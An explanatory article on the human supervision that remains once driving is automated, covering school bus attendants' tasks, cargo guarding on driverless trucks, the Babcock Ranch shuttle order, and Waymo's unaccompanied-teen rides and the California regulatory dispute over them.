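# Human supervisors and guards on automated vehicles: school buses, freight trucks and convoys

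## Automated driving and the work that is not driving

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and watches the road by itself. Companies in the United States already run trucks and taxis on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and for about ten years writers on schools, freight and labour have argued over what this means for drivers and whether anyone still needs to travel with the vehicle. Driving is only part of a driver's job, and automating it does not settle who does the rest. A school bus driver also keeps order among the children and sees them on and off. A truck driver is often the only person near a load that a thief might want. Some vehicles carry a second person for this kind of work. An attendant, also called a monitor or aide on American school buses, looks after passengers and does not drive. A guard, armed or unarmed, protects the load or the people in the vehicle.

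### What counts as driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as standard J3016. The engineering association's standard sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Its central term is the "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short, which has six parts: steering; speeding up and slowing down; watching the surroundings for objects and events; responding to them; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures. Choosing destinations and scheduling trips are not part of it. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions, such as on certain roads or in a mapped part of a city.

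Systems at Levels 3, 4 and 5 all meet that definition, but at Level 3 a person must stand ready to take over when the system asks. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must handle its own failures and bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help, and at Level 5 it can also drive in all conditions in which a human could. The debate over attendants and guards therefore starts at Level 4, the lowest level at which no human driver is needed. The current revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes the level as "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", with a warning that this short description is not the formal definition. The description excludes only the need for human driving, so a Level 4 vehicle may still need a person for other work.

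None of the six parts of the driving task concerns passengers or cargo. A system could perform all of them perfectly while two children fought in the back row of a school bus, or while somebody cut the lock off a truck's trailer at a red light. The omission fits the purpose of the levels, which is to give engineers and lawyers a common way to state who or what is driving. SAE International presents the 2026 text as a taxonomy, not a safety standard. Confusion starts when people take "Level 4" to settle whether a vehicle needs anyone in it.

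Two related definitions make the gap clearer. "Driverless operation" covers both empty vehicles and those whose occupants neither drive nor stand ready to drive. A bus with forty children and an attendant is therefore in driverless operation, and so is a truck with an armed guard in the cab. SAE International advises against the term "unmanned". The "minimal risk condition" is the stable stop that a Level 4 vehicle must reach when it cannot continue. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle with a fault turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance. "Risk" here means the risk of a crash. A trailer full of electronics may be most exposed to theft when it is parked on the shoulder of an empty highway at night. If a bus full of seven-year-olds stops on the shoulder of a busy road without an attendant, the children are beside traffic with no one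 to keep them in their seats.

SAE International recognises some human work around driverless vehicles, which it calls fleet operations. This includes checking that vehicles are fit to go out, authorising trips, managing emergencies, answering customers, repairing breakdowns, and dealing with the police and other authorities as the responsible party. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention looking after children or protecting cargo, and most of the listed tasks can be done in an office or a depot.

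### Driverless vehicles in late 2026

Four American companies have hauled freight without a driver: Aurora on long highway routes, Kodiak in the Texas oilfields, Gatik on short repeated trips between warehouses and shops, and Bot Auto in Texas. In several cities, robotaxis carry paying passengers with the driver's seat empty.

Aurora has published the most about its plans. Its automated trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), which describes a sector that had seemed close to takeoff for years while many of its startups failed. An American long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so the total equals four or five years of one person's work. In July the company brought out a second generation of trucks, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation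 of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026). Roush, which fits the equipment, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (FleetOwner, 2026).

The number on the road is much smaller. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of the year, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). The same article reports second-quarter revenue of $2 million and a net loss of $270 million. Paxton counted an agreement with the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines for 500 trucks as a sale, but CFi.CN described it as a memorandum of understanding for 2027 and 2028, which is less binding than a sale. In October Aurora was forecasting 2027 revenue 150 percent above its level in late 2026, and Volvo and its partners had started a service in Texas,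 according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). Driverless freight is therefore a real but still small business, with firm plans to grow.

In those results, Aurora says it expects its 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, at a target price of more than $2 a mile. That is up to 200,000 miles a year per truck, roughly double what one human driver covers. Trucks reach that mileage by running through the night. A guard has to sleep, so a company that wanted one on every trip would need at least two people per truck or would give up much of the extra running time.

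The Swedish company Einride makes electric trucks with no cab, so there is no seat for a guard. Any human protection has to come from another vehicle, from staff at either end of the route or from someone watching remotely. A shipper who buys such a truck therefore rules out an on-board guard, even if no one considered the question.

### The school bus and the guarded truck

People who argue that automation will leave a person on board often cite two vehicles, and the school bus was an early example. In late 2016, soon after the US Department of Transportation issued a policy on testing and deploying automated vehicles, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet argued that even a self-driving bus would need an adult to look after the children and help them on and off. The magazine also saw a use for automation with the driver still in place, because a driver with less driving to do could deal with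 a quarrel while the bus was moving.

Daniel Gross considered automating school buses in response to a driver shortage in strategy+business' *Tech is no cure-all where emotions run high*. In Wake County, North Carolina, the number of schoolchildren had risen by 25 percent in a decade while the number of bus drivers had fallen by 18 percent, and starting pay was $12.55 an hour. Gross wrote that automation looked like an obvious solution, since no driver would have to get up before dawn, work a split shift or listen to screaming children. But Gross expected parents to revolt if a district tried it, and thought that airport shuttles, taxis and company fleets would have to prove the technology first.

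That objection is about trust in the driving, and robotaxis have since begun to provide the kind of proof Gross had in mind. Better driving does not address the magazine's objection, because a machine that isn't bothered by the noise still won't quiet anyone down. Some enthusiasts conceded this. Even Getting Smart's *By 2025, Swarms of Self-Driving Vehicles Will Transport Students to Learning Sites*, whose confident forecast about the driving did not come true, put a monitor in each van, usually a parent or a high school student trained to keep the peace and handle emergencies.

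Peter (2019), in *Prediction Machines*, a blog review of the 2018 book of the same name on the business uses of AI, reports that the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb imagined people would have to ride with automated trucks to prevent theft. Peter did not believe it, seeing no reason why a convoy with nobody in it would face more risk than trucks do now, and argued that the cameras the vehicles need for driving can also identify thieves. Peter expected plenty of human work in loading and unloading, but very few people on long trips.

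Peter is right to compare a driverless truck with today's truck, whose lone driver may be asleep or at lunch when thieves arrive. But the review contains no theft figures, and cameras solve only part of the problem. A recording helps to catch a thief afterwards if the police follow it up and the thief's face is visible, but it does not stop the thief from opening the trailer.

Mining trucks are easier to run without a person on board than these two vehicles, because little work remains once the driving is automatic. Rio Tinto first drove ore trucks at its mines in Western Australia remotely from offices in Perth, then put dozens of self-driving trucks to work at the mines in 2016, according to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The mines are more than a thousand miles from the nearest major city. The trucks carry no passengers, and iron ore is an unlikely target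 for theft in the middle of the Pilbara region.

### Five functions of supervision

A good deal of work remains on a bus once the driving is automated. Many city bus drivers act as first responders on their vehicles, mostly without extra pay or resources, according to Streetsblog California's *Will Autonomous Buses Force Drivers Out of a Job* (2022). "Looking after the passengers" and "guarding the load" are too broad to compare with what a camera or an alarm can do, so it helps to divide supervision into five functions.

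| Function | On a school bus | On a freight truck |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | A child at the back has gone pale and silent | The same van has been behind the truck since the warehouse |
| Judging what it calls for | The shouting is a game, or it is the start of a fight | The man flagging the truck down is a police officer, a stranded motorist or a robber |
| Acting physically | Unstrapping a wheelchair and getting its user out of a smoke-filled bus | Closing a trailer door that has come open |
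| Deterring by being present | An older pupil leaves a younger one alone because an adult sits two rows away | A thief sees someone in the cab and picks another truck |
| Answering for the outcome | A parent asks the attendant why a child got off at the wrong stop | A guard who signed for the load has to explain the broken seal |

The first three happen in sequence and resemble a scheme from economics. *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) divides any task into data, prediction, judgment and action. In driving, the data are what the cameras see, the prediction is what a human driver would do next, judgment weighs the consequences, and the action is to steer or brake. Noticing that a child is ill takes data and prediction in this sense, and software has made both cheap. Agrawal and colleagues expected cheaper prediction to raise the value of judgment.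 For example, as software gets better at anticipating crimes, employers may want more private security guards who combine ethical judgment with policing skills. They added that the need for human judgment can shift, because software can learn to predict what a person would decide. Nine years later, it is risky to assume that judging will stay with people while machines do the noticing. Physical action is harder to hand over to machines, since neither a camera nor a voice over a loudspeaker can unstrap a wheelchair.

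Deterrence and answerability do not fit the scheme, since neither is a step in carrying out a task. When deterrence works, nothing happens, so its effect is hard to measure and easy to credit to whoever was on board. It also depends on what an offender believes. A visible camera might deter thieves as well as a guard does, or it might stop working once they learn that nobody comes when it records them. If a truck has no cab, everyone on the road can tell that nobody is aboard.

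The person who answers for the outcome can be far from the vehicle. SAE International lists a responsible agent for dealings with the police among fleet operations, and that agent can work at a desk. Which organisation the agent works for matters more. Aurora sells its service in two ways, according to CFi.CN. In one, Aurora holds the operating permits, controls the truck and carries the insurance. In the other, which it calls driver as a service and prices from 85 cents a mile, the carrier buys and manages the trucks and subscribes to the automated driving system and related services. Aurora plans to move customers to the subscription from 2027, and responsibility for the load will presumably pass to the carriers as they switch.

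Many people want a named adult to be accountable when children travel. In an opinion piece for School Bus Fleet, the company HopSkipDrive argued that districts need to know exactly who is behind the wheel, and that parents need someone vetted and capable of human judgment in high-stakes moments. The company sells rides with human drivers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, it is reasonable to want a person whom the school has checked and can question afterwards, though it is less clear that this person has to be in the vehicle.

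### Three separate claims

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a task remains once the driving is automated, that a human must do it, and that the human must be on board. Each claim needs its own evidence. Nobody seriously disputes that children will still fall ill and hit each other on self-driving buses. This shows only that the task of looking after them remains, but writers often conclude from this alone that the bus needs a paid adult on board.

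Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2019 study of radiologists. Image-recognition software directly affects two of the 29 tasks that an official US database lists for the occupation. The study asked whether radiologists should keep doing the other 27, some of which might suit a family doctor or an experienced technician better. On a bus, devices as well as other people could take over the driver's remaining tasks. One candidate is Getting Smart's high school monitor, who would ride on board without a driver's licence or a driver's wage.

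Education Next's *Who’s Ready to Put Their Kid on a Self-Driving School Bus?* describes Hannah, a concept vehicle from the Seattle design firm Teague. Hannah is a self-driving pod that picks up as many as six children at their homes and uses facial recognition to check that the right child is getting in. An adult elsewhere can watch the children and talk to them. Teague thus accepted that children still need supervision and that a human should do at least part of it, but not that the human must be on board. A remote adult could plausibly notice problems and judge what to do, but could not physically help a choking child.

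Even the physical work does not always require someone on board. Dock workers load trucks without travelling with them, and a teacher could meet a bus at the school gate and help a pupil in a wheelchair down the ramp. But nobody may be waiting at the pupil's stop near home, and if the bus fills with smoke between stops, only the people already inside can help immediately. The case for a person on board rests mostly on these situations and on how long anyone else would take to arrive.

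## What the adult on a school bus does

The US Department of Labor's occupational database, O*NET, divides the care of children on a school run between two jobs. O*NET OnLine's *School Bus Monitors* lists 18 tasks for attendants. O*NET OnLine's *Bus Drivers, School* lists care tasks alongside driving, such as keeping order, escorting small children across roads and reporting bad behaviour to the school. Seat belts, wheelchair lifts and evacuations appear only on the monitors' list, and first aid only on the drivers'.

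Most drivers have no monitor to share this work with. The United States had 396,800 school bus drivers in 2025 and 71,400 monitors in 2024, or about one monitor for every five or six drivers. These figures count workers, not buses, so they only roughly show how many buses carry a monitor. But even if every monitor rode on a different bus, most drivers would be the only adult on board.

### Getting on and crossing the road

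As the bus nears a morning stop, the driver checks who is waiting, who is still running down the street and whether traffic is slowing. Nevada law, as described in a Nevada Legislature bill to amend it, generally requires the driver to switch on flashing red lights whenever the bus stops to load or unload pupils. It also requires a mechanical arm that swings out from the front of the bus and makes people walk around it. This keeps small children out of the driver's blind spot just ahead of the bumper.

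Someone then has to decide when a child may cross and whether the child can cross alone. The bus's lights do not guarantee that cars will stop. In a Governors Highway Safety Association survey, 46 percent of parents of bus riders reported close calls with drivers passing illegally near buses or school zones (Acevedo, 2026, *Survey Highlights Close Calls of Illegal Passing Involving School Buses Riders*). A lone driver who walks a six-year-old across the road leaves the other children on the bus with no adult. If there is also an attendant, one adult can walk the child across while the other stays on the bus.

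More children die on foot around school buses than inside them. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, counted 204 people aged 18 or under who died between 2015 and 2024 in crashes involving school vehicles (*School-Transportation-Related Traffic Crashes*, 2026). Of these, 39 were riding in the school vehicle, 77 were pedestrians, 78 were in other vehicles, and the remaining ten were mostly cyclists. More than half of the pedestrians were between five and ten years old. School vehicles struck 44 of the 77 pedestrians, and other vehicles struck the rest.

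The figure of 77 only approximates the number of children who died catching or leaving a bus, because NHTSA includes crashes that involved a school vehicle only indirectly and leaves out crashes on some private property, such as certain parking lots. The Kansas State Department of Education produces a narrower count by asking every state each year about children killed in or around the loading area. States reported 25 such deaths in the five school years starting with 2020–21, according to its *2024-2025 National School Bus Loading and Unloading Survey* (2025). School buses killed 16 of these children and passing vehicles killed nine. The true total may be higher, since New Jersey, New Mexico, North Dakota and the District of Columbia refused to take part in the latest of those years.

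In 2024–25 the bus itself killed all six children in the survey, who were aged five to nine. Four were in front of the bus when it moved off. Two of them had been running to catch it and two had just got off. A nine-year-old girl in Missouri was running alongside when the bus turned left. In Wisconsin a five-year-old boy dropped something after getting off at school and crawled under the bus to fetch it. The next edition of the survey reported five pupils killed by school buses (Ekbatani, 2026, *Latest Loading, Unloading Survey Reports Five Student Fatalities by School Bus*).

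These deaths support the case for an adult on board less than they seem to, though they are often the first thing people think of when they argue for one. Seeing a child in front of the bumper is part of the driving task. An automated bus with sensors low on every side might detect a five-year-old whom a driver in a high seat cannot see, and it could stay stopped until the space was clear, though no record from driverless school buses yet shows that it would. But an attendant standing on the pavement could have called back the boy in Wisconsin before he crawled under the bus, or pulled him out.

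A sensor or a person could also monitor the doors. *Student Fatally Injured while Boarding a School Bus* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how a five-year-old in Standish, Maine, reached the bus in December 2025 as its doors were closing and put his left arm between them. The doors pinned his arm and the bus drove off, dragging him about 280 feet before he fell and it ran over him. The only people the report mentions on board are the driver and a seven-year-old who had just got on. The following autumn, a bus in New York dragged a four-year-old girl whose backpack had caught in its door, according to *New York 4-Year-Old Dragged by School Bus After Backpack Catches in Door* (Acevedo, 2026). An adult at the door would probably have seen either child. A sensor that kept the bus from moving with something caught in the door might have worked as well,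 even if nobody was looking.

### Between stops

Before the bus leaves a stop, every child who needs a restraint must be in one. Monitors operate the wheelchair lift, strap wheelchairs to the floor and buckle seat belts. Much of the skill is in noticing problems, such as a slack strap or a child who has learned to open the buckle. The monitor then decides whether the bus can go.

A moving school bus is a safe place for children. According to the National Safety Council's *School Bus*, about 6 percent of the people killed in school bus-related crashes from 2015 to 2024 were school bus passengers, while about 71 percent were in other vehicles. The remaining risks to children on the bus come largely from each other, illness and their own behaviour.

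Monitors are supposed to prevent fights or calm them down. They have to tell a game from a quarrel, decide whom to separate, and sometimes stand in the aisle between two pupils. Drivers do the same job with a mirror and a raised voice. When O*NET asked drivers how often they face conflict at work, 32 percent chose "once a week or more but not every day". About half reported distracting or uncomfortable noise every day. Neither answer measures bullying, because the conflicts may include arguments with parents and bullying can be quiet. NHTSA's figures cover only fatal crashes, so they leave out both bullying and injuries from fights.

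A driver who deals with any of this has to look away from the road. At 30 miles an hour, a full-size school bus travels 88 feet, more than twice its length, during a two-second look in the mirror. Automation would remove this conflict, and an adult who isn't driving might watch the children better than the lone driver does now.

When a child goes pale or has a seizure, the adult must decide whether to stop for an ambulance, drive on to the school or phone a parent, while giving any first aid needed. O*NET's job description for drivers includes keeping up their knowledge of first aid, but the one for monitors does not mention it, so a district that replaced drivers with attendants would have to add it to the attendants' job.

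The person who falls ill can also be the driver. Pupils in Pennsylvania stopped a moving bus after their driver had a medical emergency, according to Acevedo's *Pennsylvania Students Stop School Bus After Driver Experiences Medical Emergency* (2026). An automated driving system would have spared them from having to stop the bus. But if the only attendant on a driverless bus collapsed, the children would have no adult able to help them, even though the bus could drive on or pull over safely.

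Strangers rarely get onto a school bus, and the adult at the door normally knows who belongs there. *Unauthorized Passenger Found Sleeping on Atlanta School Bus During Route* (Acevedo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a driver found someone, apparently a homeless person, asleep on the bus during its route and faced leave as a result. A camera with face recognition could flag a passenger who is not on the list. Someone would still have to decide whether the passenger was dangerous, a substitute teacher or a cold person looking for somewhere to sleep, and if necessary get them off the bus without frightening the children.

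Evacuation is the most physical of the tasks. Monitors direct pupils in drills and get them out in real emergencies. In an emergency, they choose an exit away from the fire or traffic, unfasten pupils who cannot unfasten themselves, and keep everyone together outside. Death counts are a poor measure of how often this is necessary because they omit evacuations in which everyone survives, an outcome that a competent adult makes more likely. Between 2015 and 2024, 31 single-vehicle crashes killed someone riding in a school vehicle. Of these, 18 began with the vehicle hitting a fixed object and only one began with a fire or explosion.

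Monitors also guide the driver when the bus reverses and watch for trains at railway crossings. Both tasks help with the driving, so a system that does all of the driving would have to take them over.

### The handover and the last walk down the aisle

School staff can meet the children as they get off in the morning, but in the afternoon the adult on the bus may be the last person from the school to see them. For a young child, the adult has to check who is waiting at the stop and whether that person may collect the child. If nobody has come, the adult keeps the child on board and calls the dispatcher. O*NET includes talking with parents about behaviour in the monitor's job, but neither of its lists mentions handing a child over. Software could compare a face or a code with a list of approved adults, but the decision is harder when the list is out of date or the approved adult turns up drunk.

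When the last child has left, somebody has to walk to the back of the bus and look on and under the seats. O*NET's summary of the monitor's job includes inspections after the trip, though it does not mention sleeping children. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *CCSD employee arrested in connection with child left on bus* reports that police in the Las Vegas area arrested a driver who had allegedly failed to deliver a pre-kindergarten girl to her school and parked the bus at the depot with her still on it. The driver had started with the district that month. Some buses have an alarm that sounds until someone walks to the back to switch it off, but it doesn't ensure that the person checks the seats. This check is one of the easier parts of the job to hand over, because a depot worker could do it if one met every bus, and a camera or motion sensor could probably do it more reliably than a tired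 driver.

### Who gets an attendant

For many pupils with disabilities, the decision to put an attendant on the bus depends on the child's needs. Federal special education law allows a pupil's individual education plan to include transport, and the group that writes the plan can specify an adult on the bus. It might do so for a child who has seizures, runs off or cannot sit safely without help. Head Start, the federal preschool programme for low-income families, has long required at least one monitor on the buses that carry its pupils, with some exceptions. States and districts add their own rules. A ten-year-old without special needs typically rides with no adult except the driver.

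This way of assigning attendants makes it hard to tell how much they help. If a district found more injuries on buses with an attendant, the attendants might be doing badly, or they might be riding with the children most likely to get hurt. Differences in reporting also distort the comparison, because an attendant paid to notice fights will report more of them than a driver watching the traffic.

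National death counts cannot show whether attendants make school buses safer, because neither NHTSA nor the Kansas State Department of Education breaks deaths down by whether an attendant was on board. There are also only a handful of loading deaths a year nationally, so it would take a very long time to detect a difference. A better study would follow the same routes before and after a district added or cut attendants and compare them with routes where nothing changed. It would measure falls, fights, missed restraints and time to get help instead of deaths, with people counting incidents from the buses' own video rather than from staff reports. Without such results, the case for attendants rests on the tasks they do and on individual incidents, which show that an adult can help but not how often one does.

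### When the adult is there and does not notice

In other incidents, an attendant was present but made no difference, or made things worse. On 13 October 2026 a child on a school bus in the Las Vegas area got loose and moved around for about 19 minutes while the bus travelled at up to 67 miles an hour. Near an intersection the child opened the rear emergency door, which set off an alarm, and fell out of the moving bus. The aide was unaware, according to the arrest report described in Cedar News' *Child fell from moving school bus while aide was unaware* (2026). The aide now faces charges, according to Acevedo's *Unsecured Child Roamed Nevada School Bus for 19 Minutes Before Falling Out* (2026).

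The bus had a driver, an attendant, a camera and a door alarm. The camera recorded the whole episode, but apparently nobody was watching the video live. The alarm sounded only once the door was open. The attendant, the only person free to walk over and buckle the child back in, did not notice that it was necessary. A buckle sensor or a remote worker watching the video could have given a warning in the first minute. Neither could have put the child back in the seat, so the best arrangement for that bus would have been an attendant on board plus a sensor or remote worker to alert them.

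Falls like this one rarely kill. Three of the 31 single-vehicle crashes that killed school vehicle occupants between 2015 and 2024 began with someone falling or jumping out. The federal figures do not count children who wander the aisle unharmed, so they do not show how often children get out of their seats.

Some attendants have been accused of hurting the children in their care. Police near Denver arrested an aide after video appeared to show an assault on a ten-year-old boy who does not speak, according to School Transportation News' *Colorado School Bus Aid Arrested, Charged with Abusing Student*. In Las Vegas, police accused an aide of forcefully grabbing and pushing a ten-year-old girl in special education, and accused the driver, who might have been a check on the aide, of neglect and of failing to report it, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Two arrested after police say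 student mistreated*. Video provided the evidence in both cases, including that of the boy, who could hardly have described the alleged assault himself.

News reports tend to cover the worst cases, and a handful of arrests among some 70,000 monitors is no evidence of how the typical one behaves. The arrests do show that an adult hired to supervise pupils may fail to do so. Training might reduce such failures, and some districts seem to be at an early stage of providing it. *Evaluate, Start Developing School Bus Attendant Training Programs at TSD Conference* (Gray, 2026) describes a session at a 2026 national conference on transporting pupils with disabilities, which was meant to help districts evaluate or start attendant training and write proper job descriptions. A district that removed the driver and left the attendant in sole charge would rely much more heavily on that training.

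### Which tasks need hands on the spot

The monitor's 18 tasks look quite different when the bus drives itself. O*NET does not group them this way, so the grouping below is a judgement about what each task requires.

| What the task requires | Tasks on O*NET's list for monitors |
|---|---|
| Someone physically there | Helping children with disabilities or behavioural problems on and off; fastening belts and wheelchair straps; working the wheelchair lift; escorting young children across roads; evacuating the bus |
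| Watching and talking, with hands as a last resort | Monitoring conduct; preventing or calming fights; directing pupils on and off; directing evacuation drills; answering pupils' questions and complaints |
| Software, or staff at a desk or depot | Announcing stops; working the doors; reporting delays; writing reports; talking to parents about problems; cleaning |
| Nothing beyond the automated driving system | Guiding the bus in reverse; watching for trains |

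Five of the 18 tasks clearly need a person's hands or body. Four of those five happen mostly at stops, where school staff could do them, or a parent could if the parent always arrived on time and knew how to secure a wheelchair.

Of the five functions of supervision, only acting physically requires a person on the bus. Cameras and sensors could notice much of what an attendant is there to notice, and in Nevada they would probably have done it better than the attendant. A person elsewhere could judge what to do and answer to parents, although a child's colour, breathing and smell are easier to assess from the next seat.

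It is harder to say whether deterring misbehaviour requires an adult on the bus. How soon pupils would learn to ignore a voice from a loudspeaker probably depends on their age and on whether the school punishes them afterwards.

How much a bus needs an adult therefore depends on who is riding. Pupils in Pennsylvania stopped a bus by themselves. A group of sixteen-year-olds could probably get out of a smoke-filled bus without help, but a five-year-old strapped into a wheelchair could not.

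## Children riding with no adult on board

In September 2018 the transport company Transdev began taking pupils to school in a 12-person automated electric shuttle in Babcock Ranch, a new town in Florida. They were to be the first pupils in the country to travel this way, according to METRO Magazine's *Transdev, Babcock Ranch unveil first autonomous school shuttle* (2018). Transdev promised to keep an adult attendant on board whenever pupils were riding, to make them comfortable and answer their questions about the technology.

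### Babcock Ranch and the federal order

The trial shuttle ran one day a week, starting on Friday 21 September, with at most five pupils aboard. It covered three blocks of private road at no more than 8 miles an hour, as Schlosser reported in *NHTSA Directs Operator of Driverless Shuttle to Stop Transporting Children* (2018). At that speed three blocks take perhaps two minutes, so five weeks of service could not have shown much about how children behave, even if no attendant had been aboard. Transdev planned to keep the attendant until automated vehicles became commonplace and only then consider running without one, as Schlosser reported in *Pupil Transportation Experts Remain Open, Cautious as Autonomous Projects Advance* (2018).

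In October NHTSA told Transdev to stop taking children to school in the shuttle, because the company was breaking the terms of its import permit. The shuttle did not meet federal safety standards, so Transdev had needed special permission to import it. NHTSA had granted that permission in March for a specific demonstration, and Transdev had not disclosed that it would carry schoolchildren. Transdev had deliberately never called the shuttle a school bus, but federal regulations define a school bus by its use, as a bus "likely to be used significantly" to carry pupils to or from school.

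Transdev told Schlosser that it had believed the permit covered adults and children on the same route. Parents had given permission, and many had ridden the shuttle with their children at weekends. The company ended the six-week pilot a week early "out of deference to NHTSA".

NHTSA did not decide in its order whether children can ride unsupervised, although the order is sometimes taken as a verdict on driverless school transport. The children in this case were supervised. The agency wrote that, had it known of the plan, it would have considered whether their safety required extra conditions. The order's reasoning also does not apply to small vehicles, because federal rules count a vehicle as a bus only if it is designed to carry more than ten people. A five-seat robotaxi is therefore not a school bus, even if it takes children to school every day.

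State rules could still be an obstacle. Charlie Hood, who then led the association of state directors of pupil transport, told Schlosser that most states specify which vehicles may carry pupils. Hood called the lack of an adult on driverless vehicles "a huge hurdle", but was open to small, slow ones in controlled traffic.

### Teenagers in robotaxis

Most children who now ride without an adult do so in robotaxis that their parents pay for. In July 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began letting 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix travel alone on accounts linked to a parent's or guardian's (Waymo, 2025). It has since lowered the minimum age to 13 and offers the accounts in eight cities in Arizona, Texas, Tennessee and Florida. Waymo operated in 13 areas in November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

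A parent invites the teenager by email, and the teenager needs a smartphone that runs the Waymo app. Phones made for children do not work. Teenagers may bring guests aged 13 or over, with up to four riders in all, so a group of 13-year-olds can travel with no adult. Anyone under 13 must ride with an adult. If something goes wrong, a support agent contacts the teenager and stays in touch until the problem is solved. The agent can add the parent to a three-way call or send another car.

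Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. A parent can follow the trip only if the teenager chooses to share it, which Claims Journal (2025) contrasted with Uber's arrangement. When the accounts launched, a reporter asked how Waymo confirms that the teenager and the linked adult belong to the same family, and the company did not answer that question, according to TechCrunch's *Teenagers can now hail a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix*. The link shows that an adult has agreed to the rides, but it may not show that the adult is a parent.

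Hundreds of families in Phoenix use the accounts each week, a Waymo spokesperson said in Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult*. There seem to be no public figures on how often those teenagers call for help, fall ill or run into trouble at the kerb. The lack of a well-known disaster is only weak evidence of safety. If 500 families took two rides a week, that would be about 52,000 rides a year, too few to reveal a serious event that happens once in 100,000 rides.

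### California's disputed rule

Waymo requires account holders in California to be at least 18, but parents there have sent children on rides alone. In March 2026, unions that represent Uber and Lyft drivers complained to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The unions want the commission to fine Waymo, impose further requirements and suspend its permit.

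The two sides disagree about what the commission prohibited in 2020. Its order requires companies to ensure that only adults can charter their vehicles, according to CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026). Waymo admits that its cars have carried unaccompanied minors, but argues that the order restricts only who may charter a ride, not who may take one. That reading is hard to reconcile with the 2020 decision's statement that "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied, regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle", quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026). The commission also once refused Waymo's request to change the rule. If Waymo's reading prevailed, the order would set no minimum age for a child whose parent booked the car, and only the company's own terms would keep a six-year-old from riding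 alone.

The unions have a commercial interest as well as a safety argument, since their members compete with Waymo for fares. *Rideshare drivers say Waymo is giving rides to unaccompanied kids* (Stone, 2026) quotes one driver as saying, "They should follow the same rule that we follow!" Waymo replies that ride-hail drivers themselves carry lone minors in breach of commission rules. If Waymo is right about those rules, California does not treat an adult at the wheel as sufficient supervision, and also considers who the adult is and who has checked them.

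The commission has not yet ruled. Under the schedule it set in August, the last briefs are due on 23 December 2026, and a decision may take another 60 days. In a separate proceeding, it is considering what qualifications, reporting and safety protocols to require before an automated vehicle may carry an unaccompanied minor. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision*, a September proposal, defers that question.

The commission's staff have asked Waymo how it keeps lone minors out. The company said it sets age requirements at sign-up, detects minors inside the vehicle and intervenes, and enforces its terms of service. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) reports that the staff approved Waymo's updated safety plan in August. So one purpose of monitoring the cabin in California is to find children who should not be there. If a child is found after the car has set off, the company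 must choose whether to end the trip, and leaving a 12-year-old on an unfamiliar pavement could be more dangerous than finishing it.

### Cameras, software, voices and phones

Engineers and companies have proposed several ways to supervise children from outside the vehicle. The table shows which of the five functions of supervision each one could perform. These entries are judgements, and they assume that the device works.

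| Substitute | Functions it could cover | What it records about the child |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin camera | Noticing, if someone watches live; some deterring; evidence for whoever answers afterwards | Face, behaviour and companions on every trip |
| Software that flags fights or open belts | Noticing | A log of suspected misbehaviour, some of it wrong |
| Intercom to a remote adult | Judging; some deterring; answering to parents | Voice, possibly including private conversation |
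| Identity check at the door | Noticing a wrong passenger | Face data or a code, with boarding times |
| Parent following by phone | Noticing a late or diverted vehicle; some judging | Every place the child goes |

A remote adult cannot physically help or restrain a child but can have the vehicle lock its doors, change its route or stop.

A camera works best in a small cabin. One lens can cover every passenger in a five-seat car, but the high seat backs on a full-size school bus hide much of what younger children do. Live monitoring requires staff, and a recording that no one watches live helps only after an incident, as in the Nevada fall. It is less certain that cameras deter misbehaviour. Horton, who works in pupil transport, told School Bus Fleet that many colleagues he informally polled thought an adult on board was essential. He expected children to see a bus with no driver as an invitation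 to do whatever they wanted, however many cameras it had. His view is based on experience, but no one has tested it. It might also apply better to a full bus than to a car, where a camera can clearly show who misbehaved.

Software could reduce the number of people needed to watch, depending on how often it is wrong. There seem to be no published error rates for detecting fights among children in driverless vehicles, but a hypothetical example can illustrate what to ask of a supplier. Suppose a district runs 100 buses, each carrying children for 80 minutes a day. If the software raised one false alarm per 1,000 minutes of video, staff would get eight a day. If there were also two real fights a day and the software caught 90 percent of them, fewer than one alert in five would be real. That might be tolerable if a remote worker spent half a minute on each clip, but not if every alert stopped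 the bus.

Belts are easier to check, because a switch can detect whether the buckle is closed without any video. The switch cannot detect whether the belt is across the child. It is the least intrusive device here, because it records nothing about what children say or look like. A camera pointed at the seats would catch more mistakes but record far more about the child.

The intercom is the closest substitute for an adult on board. California requires driverless services to let passengers contact the company during the ride and to respond promptly and completely, and Waymo's cars there also have a screen prompt for urgent help, according to Huneycutt. An agent can calm a frightened 13-year-old, decide whether to call an ambulance and stay on the line until it arrives, but a five-year-old may not be able to read the prompt or explain what hurts.

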